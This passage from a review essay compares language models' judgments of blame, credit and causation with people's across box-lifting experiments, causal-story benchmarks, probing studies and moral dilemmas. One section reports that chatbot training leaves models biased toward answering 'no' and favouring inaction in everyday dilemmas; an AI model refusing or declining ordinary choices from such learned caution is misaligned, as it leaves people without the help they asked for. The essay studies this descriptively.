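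The human participants saw pictures with the numbers on them. The language models got a text version with both contestants' strength, effort and force, the weight of the box, and whether the lift succeeded. They were asked to rate from 0 to 10 how much blame a contestant deserved for the loss, or how much credit for the victory. The researchers asked about one contestant at a time and also swapped the order of the two, which made four prompts per scenario.

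A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers recorded each model's rating, without an explanation, as the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. If a model gave 5 a probability of 40 percent and 10 a probability of 60 percent, its rating was 8.

### Seven formulas for blame and credit

Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven cognitive models. Each is a simple formula that computes a rating from the numbers in a scenario, with no adjustable weights that the researchers could have tuned to fit the answers.

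Three of the formulas use only a contestant's actual properties. Under the force model, contestants who exert more force get more credit and less blame. The effort model works the same way with effort. Under the strength model, stronger contestants get more credit and more blame, an assumption based partly on earlier research that found people blame stronger players more for a failure.

Another three depend on how likely a contestant was to change the outcome by trying more or less hard. After a failed lift, the calculation is the one from the refund example, with every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, as an equally likely alternative. For contestant A, with partner B, that is

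P_A = Σ P(E′) × I[E′ × S_A + F_B ≥ W]

Here E′ is an imagined level of effort for A, S_A is A's strength, F_B is the force B actually exerted, and W is the weight. I[…] is 1 if the pair would have lifted the box and 0 otherwise. After a successful lift, the calculation instead counts the lower levels of effort at which the box would have stayed on the ground.

The focal-agent model assigns blame or credit according to this chance for the contestant being judged (the "focal agent"). The non-focal-agent model uses 1 minus the partner's chance, so a contestant gets less blame if the partner could easily have saved the lift. The both-agent model averages these two numbers. The seventh formula, the ensemble model, averages the both-agent and effort models.

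Suppose the box weighs 8. A has a strength of 10 and uses 30 percent of it, while B has a strength of 5 and uses 60 percent. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fall short by 2. A would have made up the difference at 50 percent effort or more. Of the 70 levels from 31 to 100 percent, 51 are high enough, so A's chance of changing the outcome is 51/70, or about 0.73. B would have needed a force of 5, which is its full strength. Only one of the 40 levels from 61 to 100 percent is enough, so B's chance is 1/40, or 0.025. The table shows how much blame each formula assigns, with force and strength divided by 10 to put them on the same scale as the rest.

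| Cognitive model | What blame depends on | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Less blame for more force | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strength | More blame for more strength | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Effort | Less blame for more effort | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Focal-agent | The contestant's own chance of changing the outcome | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Non-focal-agent | 1 minus the partner's chance | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Both-agent | Average of focal-agent and non-focal-agent | 0.85 | 0.15 |
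| Ensemble | Average of both-agent and effort | 0.78 | 0.27 |

A judge who goes by force will blame the two equally, and one who imagines alternatives will blame A much more. But a judge who looks only at effort will also blame A more. So if someone blames A more, we can infer that they aren't going by force, but not that they use counterfactuals.

Changing the weight of the box would be a cleaner test. If the box weighed 7 instead of 8, the lift would still fail, but B could have made it succeed with 80 percent effort. B's chance of changing the outcome would rise from 0.025 to 0.525, and B's blame under the ensemble model would rise from 0.27 to 0.36. Neither contestant would have done anything differently, so the force, strength and effort models would all predict the same blame as before. Neither of the two studies of language models reports such a comparison. They rely on the pairs with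 equal strength, effort or force, and on correlations across all the scenarios.

### People went by effort and the language models by force

When two contestants exerted the same force, all three language models, not just GPT-4, gave them about the same credit or blame. People gave the weaker contestant, who had tried harder, more credit and less blame. When the contestants made the same effort, people rated them about equally, while the language models gave more credit to the stronger one and more blame to the weaker one.

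People and the language models disagreed less when the contestants were equally strong. People, GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave more credit to the contestant who had tried harder, and more blame to the one who had tried less. GPT-4o-mini did the same for credit but blamed both equally. Of the three actual-contribution models, only the force model predicts what GPT-4o and GPT-4 did in all of these comparisons.

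Failures in which both agents made equal effort are the most informative about counterfactuals. Suppose A and B have strengths of 10 and 5, both use 40 percent, and the box weighs 8. A exerts a force of 4 and B a force of 2. They would have lifted the box at 41 of the 60 higher effort levels for A and 21 of the 60 for B, so their chances of changing the outcome are 0.68 and 0.35. In cases like this, the language models put more blame on B, who was less likely to have changed the outcome. Their judgments are therefore wrong about who could have made the difference, as well as unlike people's.

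People don't follow the counterfactual very closely here either. The ensemble model assigns 0.63 to A and 0.47 to B, but people rated the two about evenly, as the effort model predicts. Across all the scenarios, though, the ensemble model fitted people's ratings best, with correlations of .92 for blame and .90 for credit.

The force model best matched the language models' ratings when the researchers considered failures and successes together. The next table gives the force model's correlations with each language model's ratings, and the correlations between the language models and people. It also covers a second experiment, in which the language models gave out bonuses.

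| Ratings | Correlated with | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after failure | Force model | .35 | .70 | .71 |
| | People | −.11 | .20 | .46 |
| Credit after success | Force model | .80 | .58 | .82 |
| | People | .89 | .79 | .90 |
| Bonus after failure | Force model | .73 | .76 | .81 |
| | People | .38 | .70 | .65 |
| Bonus after success | Force model | .71 | .72 | .95 |
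| | People | .55 | .71 | .81 |

Although force fit best of the seven formulas, its correlation of .35 with GPT-4o-mini's blame means that it accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation. It accounts for about half of the variation in GPT-4's blame, whereas the ensemble model accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in people's average blame. For credit, all three language models' judgments correlated better with people's judgments than with the force model. They seem to have something in common with people's judgments that the force model doesn't capture.

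### Bonuses

The bonus experiment used the same 55 scenarios, but the question was how large a bonus each contestant should get. The contestants hadn't known about the bonuses, so they couldn't have adjusted their effort to earn one.

Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2025) found in *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* that people based contestants' bonuses only on how much effort the contestants actually made. What contestants could have done made no difference, though it does affect judgments of responsibility. One explanation the researchers offer is that judgments of responsibility are about what caused a past outcome, while bonuses are meant to encourage future effort. In two further experiments, some contestants followed instructions about how hard to try. Participants still rewarded effort, but the exact amount mattered more when contestants had chosen it themselves.

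Like people, the language models gave smaller bonuses after a failure. But they again based the bonuses on force, while the effort model fitted the bonuses people gave almost perfectly (.98 after failures and .97 after successes).

This result suggests a different reading of the whole study. The paper's title contrasts actual with counterfactual contributions, but effort is an actual contribution too. The bonuses people give don't depend on counterfactuals at all, so a failure to think counterfactually can't explain why the language models give different ones. The bonuses differ because people reward effort and these language models reward output. That difference could also explain a good part of the gap in blame and credit. A language model that judged by effort alone would match people on all three kinds of pairs without having to imagine an alternative.

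### Failures tell us more than successes

In *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the blame and credit experiment with ten language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They again took the ratings from the probabilities of the numbers. These are the correlations with three of the cognitive models:

| Language model | Blame: force | Blame: both-agent | Blame: ensemble | Credit: force | Credit: both-agent | Credit: ensemble |
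|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −.38 | −.11 | −.33 | .90 | .78 | .75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .35 | −.33 | −.13 | .80 | .79 | .76 |
| GPT-4o | .70 | −.04 | .21 | .58 | .72 | .61 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .10 | .34 | .82 | .80 | .79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .32 | −.42 | −.29 | .80 | .79 | .75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .73 | .03 | .25 | .77 | .80 | .77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .49 | .15 | .30 | .66 | .69 | .68 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | .62 | .21 | .38 | .79 | .81 | .82 |
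| Qwen2.5-7B | −.78 | −.16 | −.49 | .85 | .79 | .80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .41 | .30 | .43 | .85 | .77 | .85 |

Every language model, including the small ones, agreed fairly well with people about credit, but the models differed on blame. Each company's larger models tended to assign blame more like people than its smaller ones did, although most of the larger models still fitted the force model better than the ensemble. Yu and colleagues also found that larger models agreed more with human labels of responsibility and blame in stories unrelated to lifting boxes.

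Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been a success than at imagining the reverse. This is possible, but the credit ratings are poor evidence that the models imagine anything. Force correlates best with the credit ratings of five language models, a formula that includes counterfactuals correlates best with those of four, and there is one tie. The formulas' predictions about successes are too similar for the experiment to distinguish them well.

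We can see why by working out the chance of changing the outcome in general. Suppose a pair lifts a box with a combined force that exceeds its weight by some surplus. The lift fails only if one contestant's force drops by more than the surplus. When imagined efforts are spread evenly between zero and the actual effort, the chance of that is about

1 − surplus / force

or zero if the surplus is larger than the contestant's force. If A and B from the first example had faced a box of weight 5, their surplus would have been 1, and each would have had a chance of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Their strengths make no difference. The contestant who exerts more force also always has at least as high a chance of changing the outcome, so a judge who goes by force and a judge who goes by counterfactuals would never put the two contestants in opposite orders.

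This also affects the pairs in which two contestants lift a box with equal force. The counterfactual part of the ensemble model gives them equal credit, and only the effort part favours the one who tried harder. GPT-4 gave them equal credit, which shows that it ignored effort, but it could still have been reasoning counterfactually.

After a failure the chance is about

1 − shortfall / unused strength

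or zero if the shortfall is larger than the unused strength. This does depend on how strong someone is, so force and counterfactuals can point to different people, as they do in the failures with equal effort.

Blame may also be harder simply because it requires reversing a rule that works for credit. After a success, a judge can do quite well by giving the higher rating to whichever contestant has the bigger numbers. But after a failure, someone who exerted more force or effort usually deserves less blame. Qwen2.5-7B apparently didn't reverse the rule. Its ratings correlated with the force model at .85 for credit and −.78 for blame, so it gave more forceful contestants higher ratings in both cases. GPT-3.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

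The bonus experiment is consistent with this explanation, since more force or effort can earn a bigger bonus whether or not the lift succeeds. In the same scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the force model after failures was .35 for blame and .73 for bonuses. So at least some of the smaller models' trouble with failures may come from the direction of the scale and have little to do with imagining alternatives. I expect this to matter less for GPT-4o and GPT-4, which already fitted the force model at about .70 for blame.

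The strongest evidence that counterfactuals played little part is how poorly the focal-agent model predicted blame. Its correlations with the ten language models' blame judgments ranged from −.54 to .15. None of the language models put much more blame on contestants who could more easily have saved the lift, and GPT-4o-mini tended to blame them less.

### Immediate answers from models of 2024 and earlier

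The prompt stated both the force and the effort of each contestant, so a language model could base its rating on either number. People saw the same numbers and mostly based their ratings on effort. The easy availability of force therefore doesn't explain why the language models preferred it to effort. But the availability of both numbers could explain why the models neglected counterfactuals, because the prompt did not state how likely each contestant was to change the outcome. Leaving force out of the prompt would show how much its presence matters.

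A bigger limitation is that the language models had to give a number straight away. To get the counterfactual right in the first example, a judge has to notice that the pair was 2 short, that A had 7 units of strength left and that B had only 2. This is easy with a few lines of working but may be hard without them. Neither study tested models that reason in writing before they answer, so the results apply only to immediate judgments.

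Research on other tasks suggests that reasoning could change the results. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 language models about patients whose habits, such as heavy drinking, may have contributed to their kidney disease. Seven of the models answered both with and without reasoning. The language models' ratings of patients' responsibility for the habit itself averaged 4.43 out of 5, and people's averaged 4.42. Models without reasoning gave lower ratings than people did when asked whether the patient was responsible for the illness, or for losing out on a transplant, while models with reasoning gave ratings close to people's.

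But reasoning did not make the language models more human-like in every way. Asked whether the patient was "at fault" for not getting the kidney, the models gave lower ratings than people did, with or without reasoning. They also tended to choose random allocation, whereas most people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, and reasoning if anything strengthened this tendency.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with people on 11 causal judgment tasks in which two causes can produce one effect. The models followed rules more strictly than people did, and written reasoning made many of them more robust to changes such as irrelevant text in the prompt. Both studies give a reason to repeat the box-lifting experiment with reasoning models, but neither measured whether blame depends on someone's chance of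 changing the outcome, so they don't show how it would turn out.

It also isn't clear why the language models based blame on force. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people value effort because it signals a willingness to cooperate and because those who try hard tend to improve. Text from the internet may emphasize results more. They also consider that the models may be unable to work out the counterfactuals, or may not treat them as relevant to blame. One could separate these last two possibilities by asking a model whether the pair would have lifted the box if A had used half their strength. If it answers correctly and still blames A and B equally, it can work out the counterfactual but doesn't use it.

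They also suggest, less convincingly, that force is a natural measure for a system that considers only how likely an outcome is. In the first example, A and B exert equal force, but asking A to try harder is far more likely to get the box off the ground. A system that considered only the likelihood of the outcome should take that difference into account.

All ten language models date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published replication on models released in 2026. The closest later experiment, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), had one of the ten, Llama-3.3-70B, judge outcomes it had helped to produce. Two agents each chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carried a higher risk of predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and each agent then said how much of the credit or blame was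 its own. The researchers compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

People who had made the safer choice claimed 47 percent of the credit on average when things went well, but accepted only 30 percent of the blame when a predator attacked. Agents who had made the safer choice took 43 percent of both. The difference between the two partners' choices affected people's ratings more after a failure than after a success, but affected the agents' ratings more after a success. As in the box-lifting task, the language model's ratings differed most from people's when it assigned blame.

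Okada and colleagues tested only one language model, which split responsibility evenly in 74 percent of its answers. They also gave the agents cautious, neutral or risk-loving personas, which may have made the agents behave more rigidly than people. And the game can't separate actual from counterfactual contributions the way the box-lifting task tries to, because the partner who made the riskier choice did more to put the pair in danger and could usually also have done more to keep it safe.

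## Norms, omissions and intentions in models' judgments of blame

The box-lifting scenarios give a number for every relevant factor. Most stories about blame contain no such numbers, but they mention rules, orders, warnings and excuses, and psychologists have found that small changes to these details can reverse people's verdicts. Researchers can make the same changes and see whether a language model's verdicts change too. Even if the verdicts change, the model may not have simulated what would otherwise have happened. It could have learned to associate broken rules with blame from its training text, since writers who mention that someone broke a rule often go on to blame that person.

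### Details that change people's verdicts

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*MoCa*, 2023) and Yu and colleagues each reviewed the psychological research on which details matter, and the table combines their lists. The first example comes from *MoCa*, and the others are illustrations.

| Detail | Usual effect on people's judgments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken norm | More causal responsibility for whoever broke the rule | Two children sit on a merry-go-round horse and break it, but only one had permission |
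| Action or omission | More for acting than for failing to act | One nurse gives the wrong drug, and another sees it and stays silent |
| Intention | More for deliberate acts | A guest breaks a vase by throwing it, or by tripping |
| Foreknowledge | More if the agent knew or should have known | A cook who serves nuts knew about the guest's allergy, or had no way to know |
| Control | More if the agent had the means to prevent the harm | A lifeguard sees a distant swimmer in trouble and has a boat, or has none |
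| Duty | More if the agent's role required preventing the harm | A parent, or a passer-by, watches a child play with matches |
| Order of events | More for later events, unless an earlier one determined what followed | Two people each put a heavy box on a shelf, which collapses under the second |

Of control, broken rules, motives and duties, only control is itself a counterfactual, because saying that a lifeguard had control means that they could have saved the swimmer. A reader can recognise the other three without working out how else things might have gone. Some psychologists think that broken rules also affect blame through counterfactuals, however, because it is easy to imagine someone following the rule.

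### Where the path model needs a counterfactual

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's path model of blame, described earlier, puts several of these details in order. People first decide whether the agent caused the harm. They then consider the agent's reasons if the harm was deliberate, or the agent's duty and ability to prevent it if it was an accident. New information can change an earlier answer and move people from one path to the other.

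Suppose a human clerk had the checker's job in the refund example. If the clerk skipped the check on purpose to finish early, people would judge that reason, which is a poor one. If the clerk forgot, they would consider whether the clerk could have prevented the mistake. The clerk clearly had a duty to compare the refund with the current policy. But if the shop had never uploaded that policy, the clerk could not have caught the error. This should reduce the blame, even though the clerk behaved in the same way.

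Counterfactuals can therefore enter the path model through the judgment of cause, if people make it with something like the but-for test, and through the judgment of preventability, which matters when the harm was unintentional. Once a judge has decided that an agent caused a harm deliberately, only the agent's reasons are left to consider. A language model could therefore agree with people about many deliberate harms without considering what else could have happened. Accidents are a better test of whether it considers alternatives, especially pairs of accidents that differ only in whether the agent could have prevented the harm.

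### The weight of each detail in *MoCa*

Nie and colleagues collected 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome. In the other 62, it is whether a harmful act was morally permissible. The researchers asked 25 people about each story, and two experts marked which details it contained. In one story, a computer usually crashes if two people use it at once, and Jane logs on when company policy reserves it for Lauren. The computer crashes, and 92 percent of people say Jane caused the crash.

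To estimate how much a detail mattered, Nie and colleagues compared the stories that had it with the stories that didn't:

weight = average P(yes) with the detail − average P(yes) without it

P(yes) is the proportion of people who answered yes, or the probability a language model assigned to that answer. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal.

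The models of the time agreed with people only a little more often than chance. Random guessing would match people about a third of the time, since the possible verdicts were yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43 percent of the causal stories and 42 percent of the moral ones.

The models also weighted the details differently. Small models didn't favour abnormal events as causes, while text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, favoured them more than people do. People gave more causal weight to breaking a prescriptive norm, a rule about what should happen, than to departing from a statistical norm, a pattern in what usually happens. GPT-4 did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite. A failure to detect the details probably doesn't explain these differences. When Nie and colleagues gave another version of GPT-3.5 a few examples and asked it to label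 the details in each story, it was right 86 percent of the time for the causal stories and 71 percent for the moral ones.

Two details in the moral stories depend on a counterfactual. The first is whether the harm would have happened anyway. In one story, a teenager is about to accidentally set off explosives that will bring a building down on him and a crowd. The only way to stop him is to drop a cinder block on his head, which will kill him. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude were much more accepting of harm in stories like this than the other models. These three models didn't need to simulate much, because the building's collapse on the teenager is given in the story.

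The second detail is whether the harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect, in which case the good outcome would have happened even without the harm. People generally find side effects more acceptable, but no model showed a clear preference for them. So the newer models responded to a counterfactual that the story more or less states, but not to one that a reader usually has to work out. That is consistent with their relying on the wording, though it is only one comparison between two details.

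The weights are rough estimates. Experiments that estimate weights this way normally assign details at random, so that other differences between the stories average out. These stories came from papers with different topics and styles, and 62 moral stories are too few for such differences to average out reliably. The results are also three years old, so they show little about how models released in 2026 would weigh the same details.

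### Giving models a rule to follow

If models notice the right details but combine them differently from people, telling the models how to combine those details might help. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, with a benchmark called HCR-Bench and a method called HCR-Reasoner.

HCR-Bench contains 1,093 stories, each with a yes-or-no question about whether something caused an outcome. The researchers took 133 stories from an existing benchmark whose answers come from experiments with people. They made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 stories in six new settings each, which added 930.

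In HCR-Reasoner, the language model first lists the events in the story, whether each one happened, and their order. It then judges whether each event was necessary for the outcome, sufficient for it, or an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, and whether it broke a norm or was intentional. Finally, a fixed rule turns these answers into a verdict. For example, when the outcome required several events together, the rule counts an event as a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional.

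In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines but forgets. Kate works in human resources and has no duty to oil them, but she knows how, notices the problem and does nothing. A machine breaks down. Kate violated no norm, but she chose not to act, so the rule counts her inaction as a cause. People also judge it to be a cause.

The table shows the percentage of HCR-Bench questions that each of six models answered correctly. The middle column shows the results when the models completed the first two stages and then reached their own verdict.

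| Language model | Story and question only | With the first two stages | With the fixed rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

The method brought every model's verdicts closer to people's, but for four of the six, nearly all of the gain came from the fixed rule. Identifying the causes, norms and intentions did not improve GPT-4o's own verdicts. It improved by almost ten points only when the rule made the decision, so the gain doesn't show that GPT-4o had begun to judge as people do. Yu and colleagues tried a lighter version, asking 32 models to consider intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation before answering. Average agreement with the human labels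 rose from 40.5 to 41.9 percent, which was lower than the 43.1 percent they got by simply asking the models to think step by step.

The results are also partly circular. Zhang and colleagues used their rule to check the rewritten stories, and it gave the expected answer for every one, so any model that identified the details perfectly would score close to 100 percent on most of the benchmark. The gains on the original stories have a similar problem. Each rewritten story keeps the answer and details of its original, so a rule that fits all the rewritten stories must fit nearly all the originals. Stories from other sources would be a fairer test.

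These scores also don't show that the models are better judges than people, although four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 66 percent. The answer key records only the majority's view, and a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous one, so individuals will often disagree with it.

The second stage does require counterfactual judgments, because the model must decide whether the outcome depended on each event. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on its answers about necessity (roughly the but-for test) but little on its answers about actual causes, which matter most in cases of overdetermination. They suggest that GPT-4 was taking a shortcut.

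### Why ranking and exact level come apart

Yu and colleagues' study, from October 2026, covers many more questions and newer models. Its 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, are about either constructed stories or real conflicts. People had described the real conflicts on a Reddit forum and asked whether they were in the wrong. In one constructed story, a general orders a platoon leader to strike one of two abandoned buildings and lets the platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of the buildings, but orders a soldier, who also knows this, to fire on that building.

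Yu and colleagues measured agreement with their two experts in two ways. The first is exact agreement on the four labels, which run from none to high. Grok-4.3 scored highest, with the 58 percent mentioned earlier. The second is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the people in a story in the same order as the experts and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Grok-4.3 also scored highest on this, with 0.627.

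A model can get every label wrong and still have a rank correlation of 1 with the experts. This would happen if the experts assigned low blame to the general, medium to the soldier and high to the platoon leader, while the model answered none, low and medium respectively.

Across the 32 models, exact agreement averaged higher for responsibility (43.1 percent) than for blame (39.8 percent), but the rank correlation was lower for responsibility (0.348) than for blame (0.400). Yu and colleagues attribute the lower exact agreement for blame to the finer judgments about severity and excuses that exact levels of blame require.

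A simpler explanation is that the experts used some labels more than others. They rated responsibility as high in 43 percent of the questions about it, but blame as high in only 32 percent. Someone who always answered "high" would therefore do about as well as the average model on responsibility, but would score only 32 percent on blame. Compared with this baseline, the models did better on blame than on responsibility, as they did on the rankings.

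The models also had less information about the scale than the experts did. The experts received written definitions of the four labels, practised on a trial set and had help from the researchers in clarifying the boundaries, while the prompts gave the models only the names of the labels. A model could therefore understand a story as the experts did and still draw the line between "medium" and "high" in a different place. The rankings don't depend on where a model draws these lines, so they are probably the better guide to whether it blames the right person. However, they cover only the constructed stories, because each question about a real conflict concerns one person.

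For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained mBERT, a much older and smaller language model, to predict the experts' labels directly from the text. It scored about 63 percent on blame in the real conflicts, higher than any of the 32 newer models, though it had the advantage of training on the experts' own labels and may have seen some test stories in translation. It scored only 19 percent on blame in most of the constructed stories, where the right answer depends on which of several people the question is about. But its score on the real conflicts shows that a model can do well there using learned associations, so a good score is no evidence of simulation.

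### Intention and duty inside the models

Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They studied the same five dimensions they had asked the larger group of models to consider. They define intention as performing the act on purpose, whether or not the person wanted the result, and voluntariness as acting without being forced. Controllability, the practical ability to prevent the outcome, is the closest of the five to a counterfactual and corresponds to the last step on the path model's route for unintentional harm.

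For each dimension, the researchers trained a probe, which is a simple classifier. The probes for intention and obligation were close to 90 percent accurate in the three larger models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes for foreknowledge were less accurate, and those for controllability and voluntariness varied more between models.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe associated with more, or less, of each dimension. An intervention passed if it moved more than half of the ratings in the expected direction and did better at this than two kinds of sham intervention. Interventions on intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at two depths in the middle and later parts of the network. Interventions on controllability passed least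 often, and only at scattered depths.

We would expect this from models that judge by motives and roles and rarely consider what someone could have prevented. But the evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. Yu and colleagues point out that an intervention that fails the test doesn't show that a model ignores the dimension. The probe may have found the wrong direction, or the model may represent controllability in a way a simple classifier can't capture.

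A probe for obligation could also succeed by detecting that someone is a parent or a supervisor, because a character's role in the constructed stories always determines whether that character has a duty to prevent the harm. Models could easily have learned from text that supervisors get blamed. Controllability varies separately from role in some of the stories, so role is a less reliable clue to controllability.

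The probes could already decode the five dimensions at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Their average accuracy was 74 percent there and 71 percent just before the final answer. The models seem to get most of their information about intention and duty from reading the story. They may still work out some alternatives to what happened as they read, which the probes weren't designed to detect.

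### Preferring inaction, and preferring "no"

People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

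People show omission bias too, so finding it in a model doesn't establish whether the model simulates. Cheung and colleagues also found a more informative bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

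Both questions offer the same two options with the same consequences. A judge who decided by comparing what would happen under each option would have to answer yes to one of the questions, so the wording must have decided some of the models' answers. The models may still simulate outcomes, because a preference for "no" might change their answers only when they find the options about equally good. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that an even more superficial change, relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", shifted models' moral judgments.

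The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a comparison described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without that training showed neither. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, also showed neither. Developers train chatbots to be cautious, and a chatbot trained to decline dangerous requests could easily come to favor declining in everyday dilemmas too, such as those about roommates.

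These experiments mostly concern what someone should do, and a model that recommends inaction won't necessarily excuse it afterwards. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), people, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet all often judged inaction immoral. It would be worth testing directly whether models treat omissions leniently when they assign blame, because failures like the checker's in the refund example are omissions.

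### Holding someone responsible without acting on it

A model can agree with people about responsibility without agreeing about what should follow from it. Hosseini and colleagues, in the study of kidney patients described earlier, call this the judgment–consequence gap. The models they tested agreed with people about responsibility for a harmful habit, but mostly left to chance which patient would get the only available kidney. People chose the patient without the habit 68 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for models with reasoning and 25 percent for models without reasoning.

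The models didn't seem to overlook responsibility when they chose. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of deciding by the patient's behaviour at 5.6 on average, compared with 3.9 for people. When models rated a patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility, then gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for not acting on it. Such explanations can be rationalisations, but these match the models' separate ratings of fairness. A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with it about 20 percent of the time.

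Neither the choice nor the fairness rating requires a counterfactual about how the patient became ill. A model that had learned that doctors shouldn't discriminate between patients would give the same answers. The gap does show that we can't use a model's rating of someone's responsibility to predict how it will treat them.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested a counterfactual, whether patients could have known about the risks. Some patients knew that their habit could cause kidney failure. Others didn't know but could easily have found out, and a third group had no easy way to find out. People's ratings of responsibility hardly differed between the three. The models rated the first two groups about equally responsible and the third much less so. Their ratings therefore depended more on whether patients could have known than on whether they actually did. The models rated patients who had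 received false information, from either a person or an AI, about as leniently as the third group.

This resembles the "should have known" standard that courts often use. It is also the clearest case in these studies of models giving more weight than people do to what someone could have done. But the scenarios state how easily the patient could have found out, so the models didn't have to infer it.

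The same is true of a comparison between diseases. The models held smokers much less responsible for needing a hip replacement than for kidney disease or lung cancer. This is correct by the but-for test, because the hip patient would have had arthritis without smoking. However, the scenario states that smoking complicates recovery from the operation and is unrelated to the arthritis.

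## Whether a model simulates alternatives or only answers as if it had

In a harder test than the kidney scenarios, the reader has to work out the alternative. Suppose the refund transcript mentions only in passing that the shop never uploaded its current policy. If a judge then blames the retriever less, it may have simulated a second search, which would also have failed. But it may instead have learned from text that people excuse a searcher when a document is missing.

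Four things could pass for simulation here, and each needs different evidence.

| What could pass for simulation | In the refund example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict that tracks the counterfactual | The judge blames the retriever less when the current policy is missing | Verdicts on pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether another search would have worked |
| A written counterfactual | The judge writes that another search would have found the current policy | The written reasoning, provided that the verdict changes in a case where the sentence would be false |
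| An internal state that represents the alternative outcome | The judge's internal activity depends on whether another search would have worked | A probe that recovers the alternative outcome from this activity, even in unfamiliar kinds of cases |
| An internal state that causes the verdict | The judge blames the retriever because of that state | A change in the verdict when researchers alter the state and leave the transcript alone |

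If a judge had memorised the excuse about missing documents, its verdicts would track the counterfactual in these transcripts even if it never represented a second search. Another judge might write out the counterfactual but still blame whoever erred first. A probe can recover information that has no effect on the verdict, so Yu and colleagues also intervened on the states that their probes of intention and obligation had found.

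The distinction is less sharp for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the writing can be the simulation. The model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a sentence saying that a second search would have succeeded could cause the verdict. Researchers could test this by changing the sentence to say that the search would have failed, then letting the model continue.

### Whether written reasons predict the next verdict

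*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to check a model's explanations against its behaviour. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is misleading if the model then says they can't. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led to correct predictions about 80 percent of the time. How convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

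This test checks what the model would have answered if the question had been different, whereas blame requires considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An explanation can therefore pass the test without involving any simulation. For example, "I blame whoever made the first mistake" would predict every verdict of a model that follows that rule. But the test can reveal when a verdict doesn't depend on the counterfactual given to explain it. If a model's explanation for blaming the retriever is that another search would have found the current policy, the model should blame the retriever less when that policy was never uploaded.

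Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

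gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

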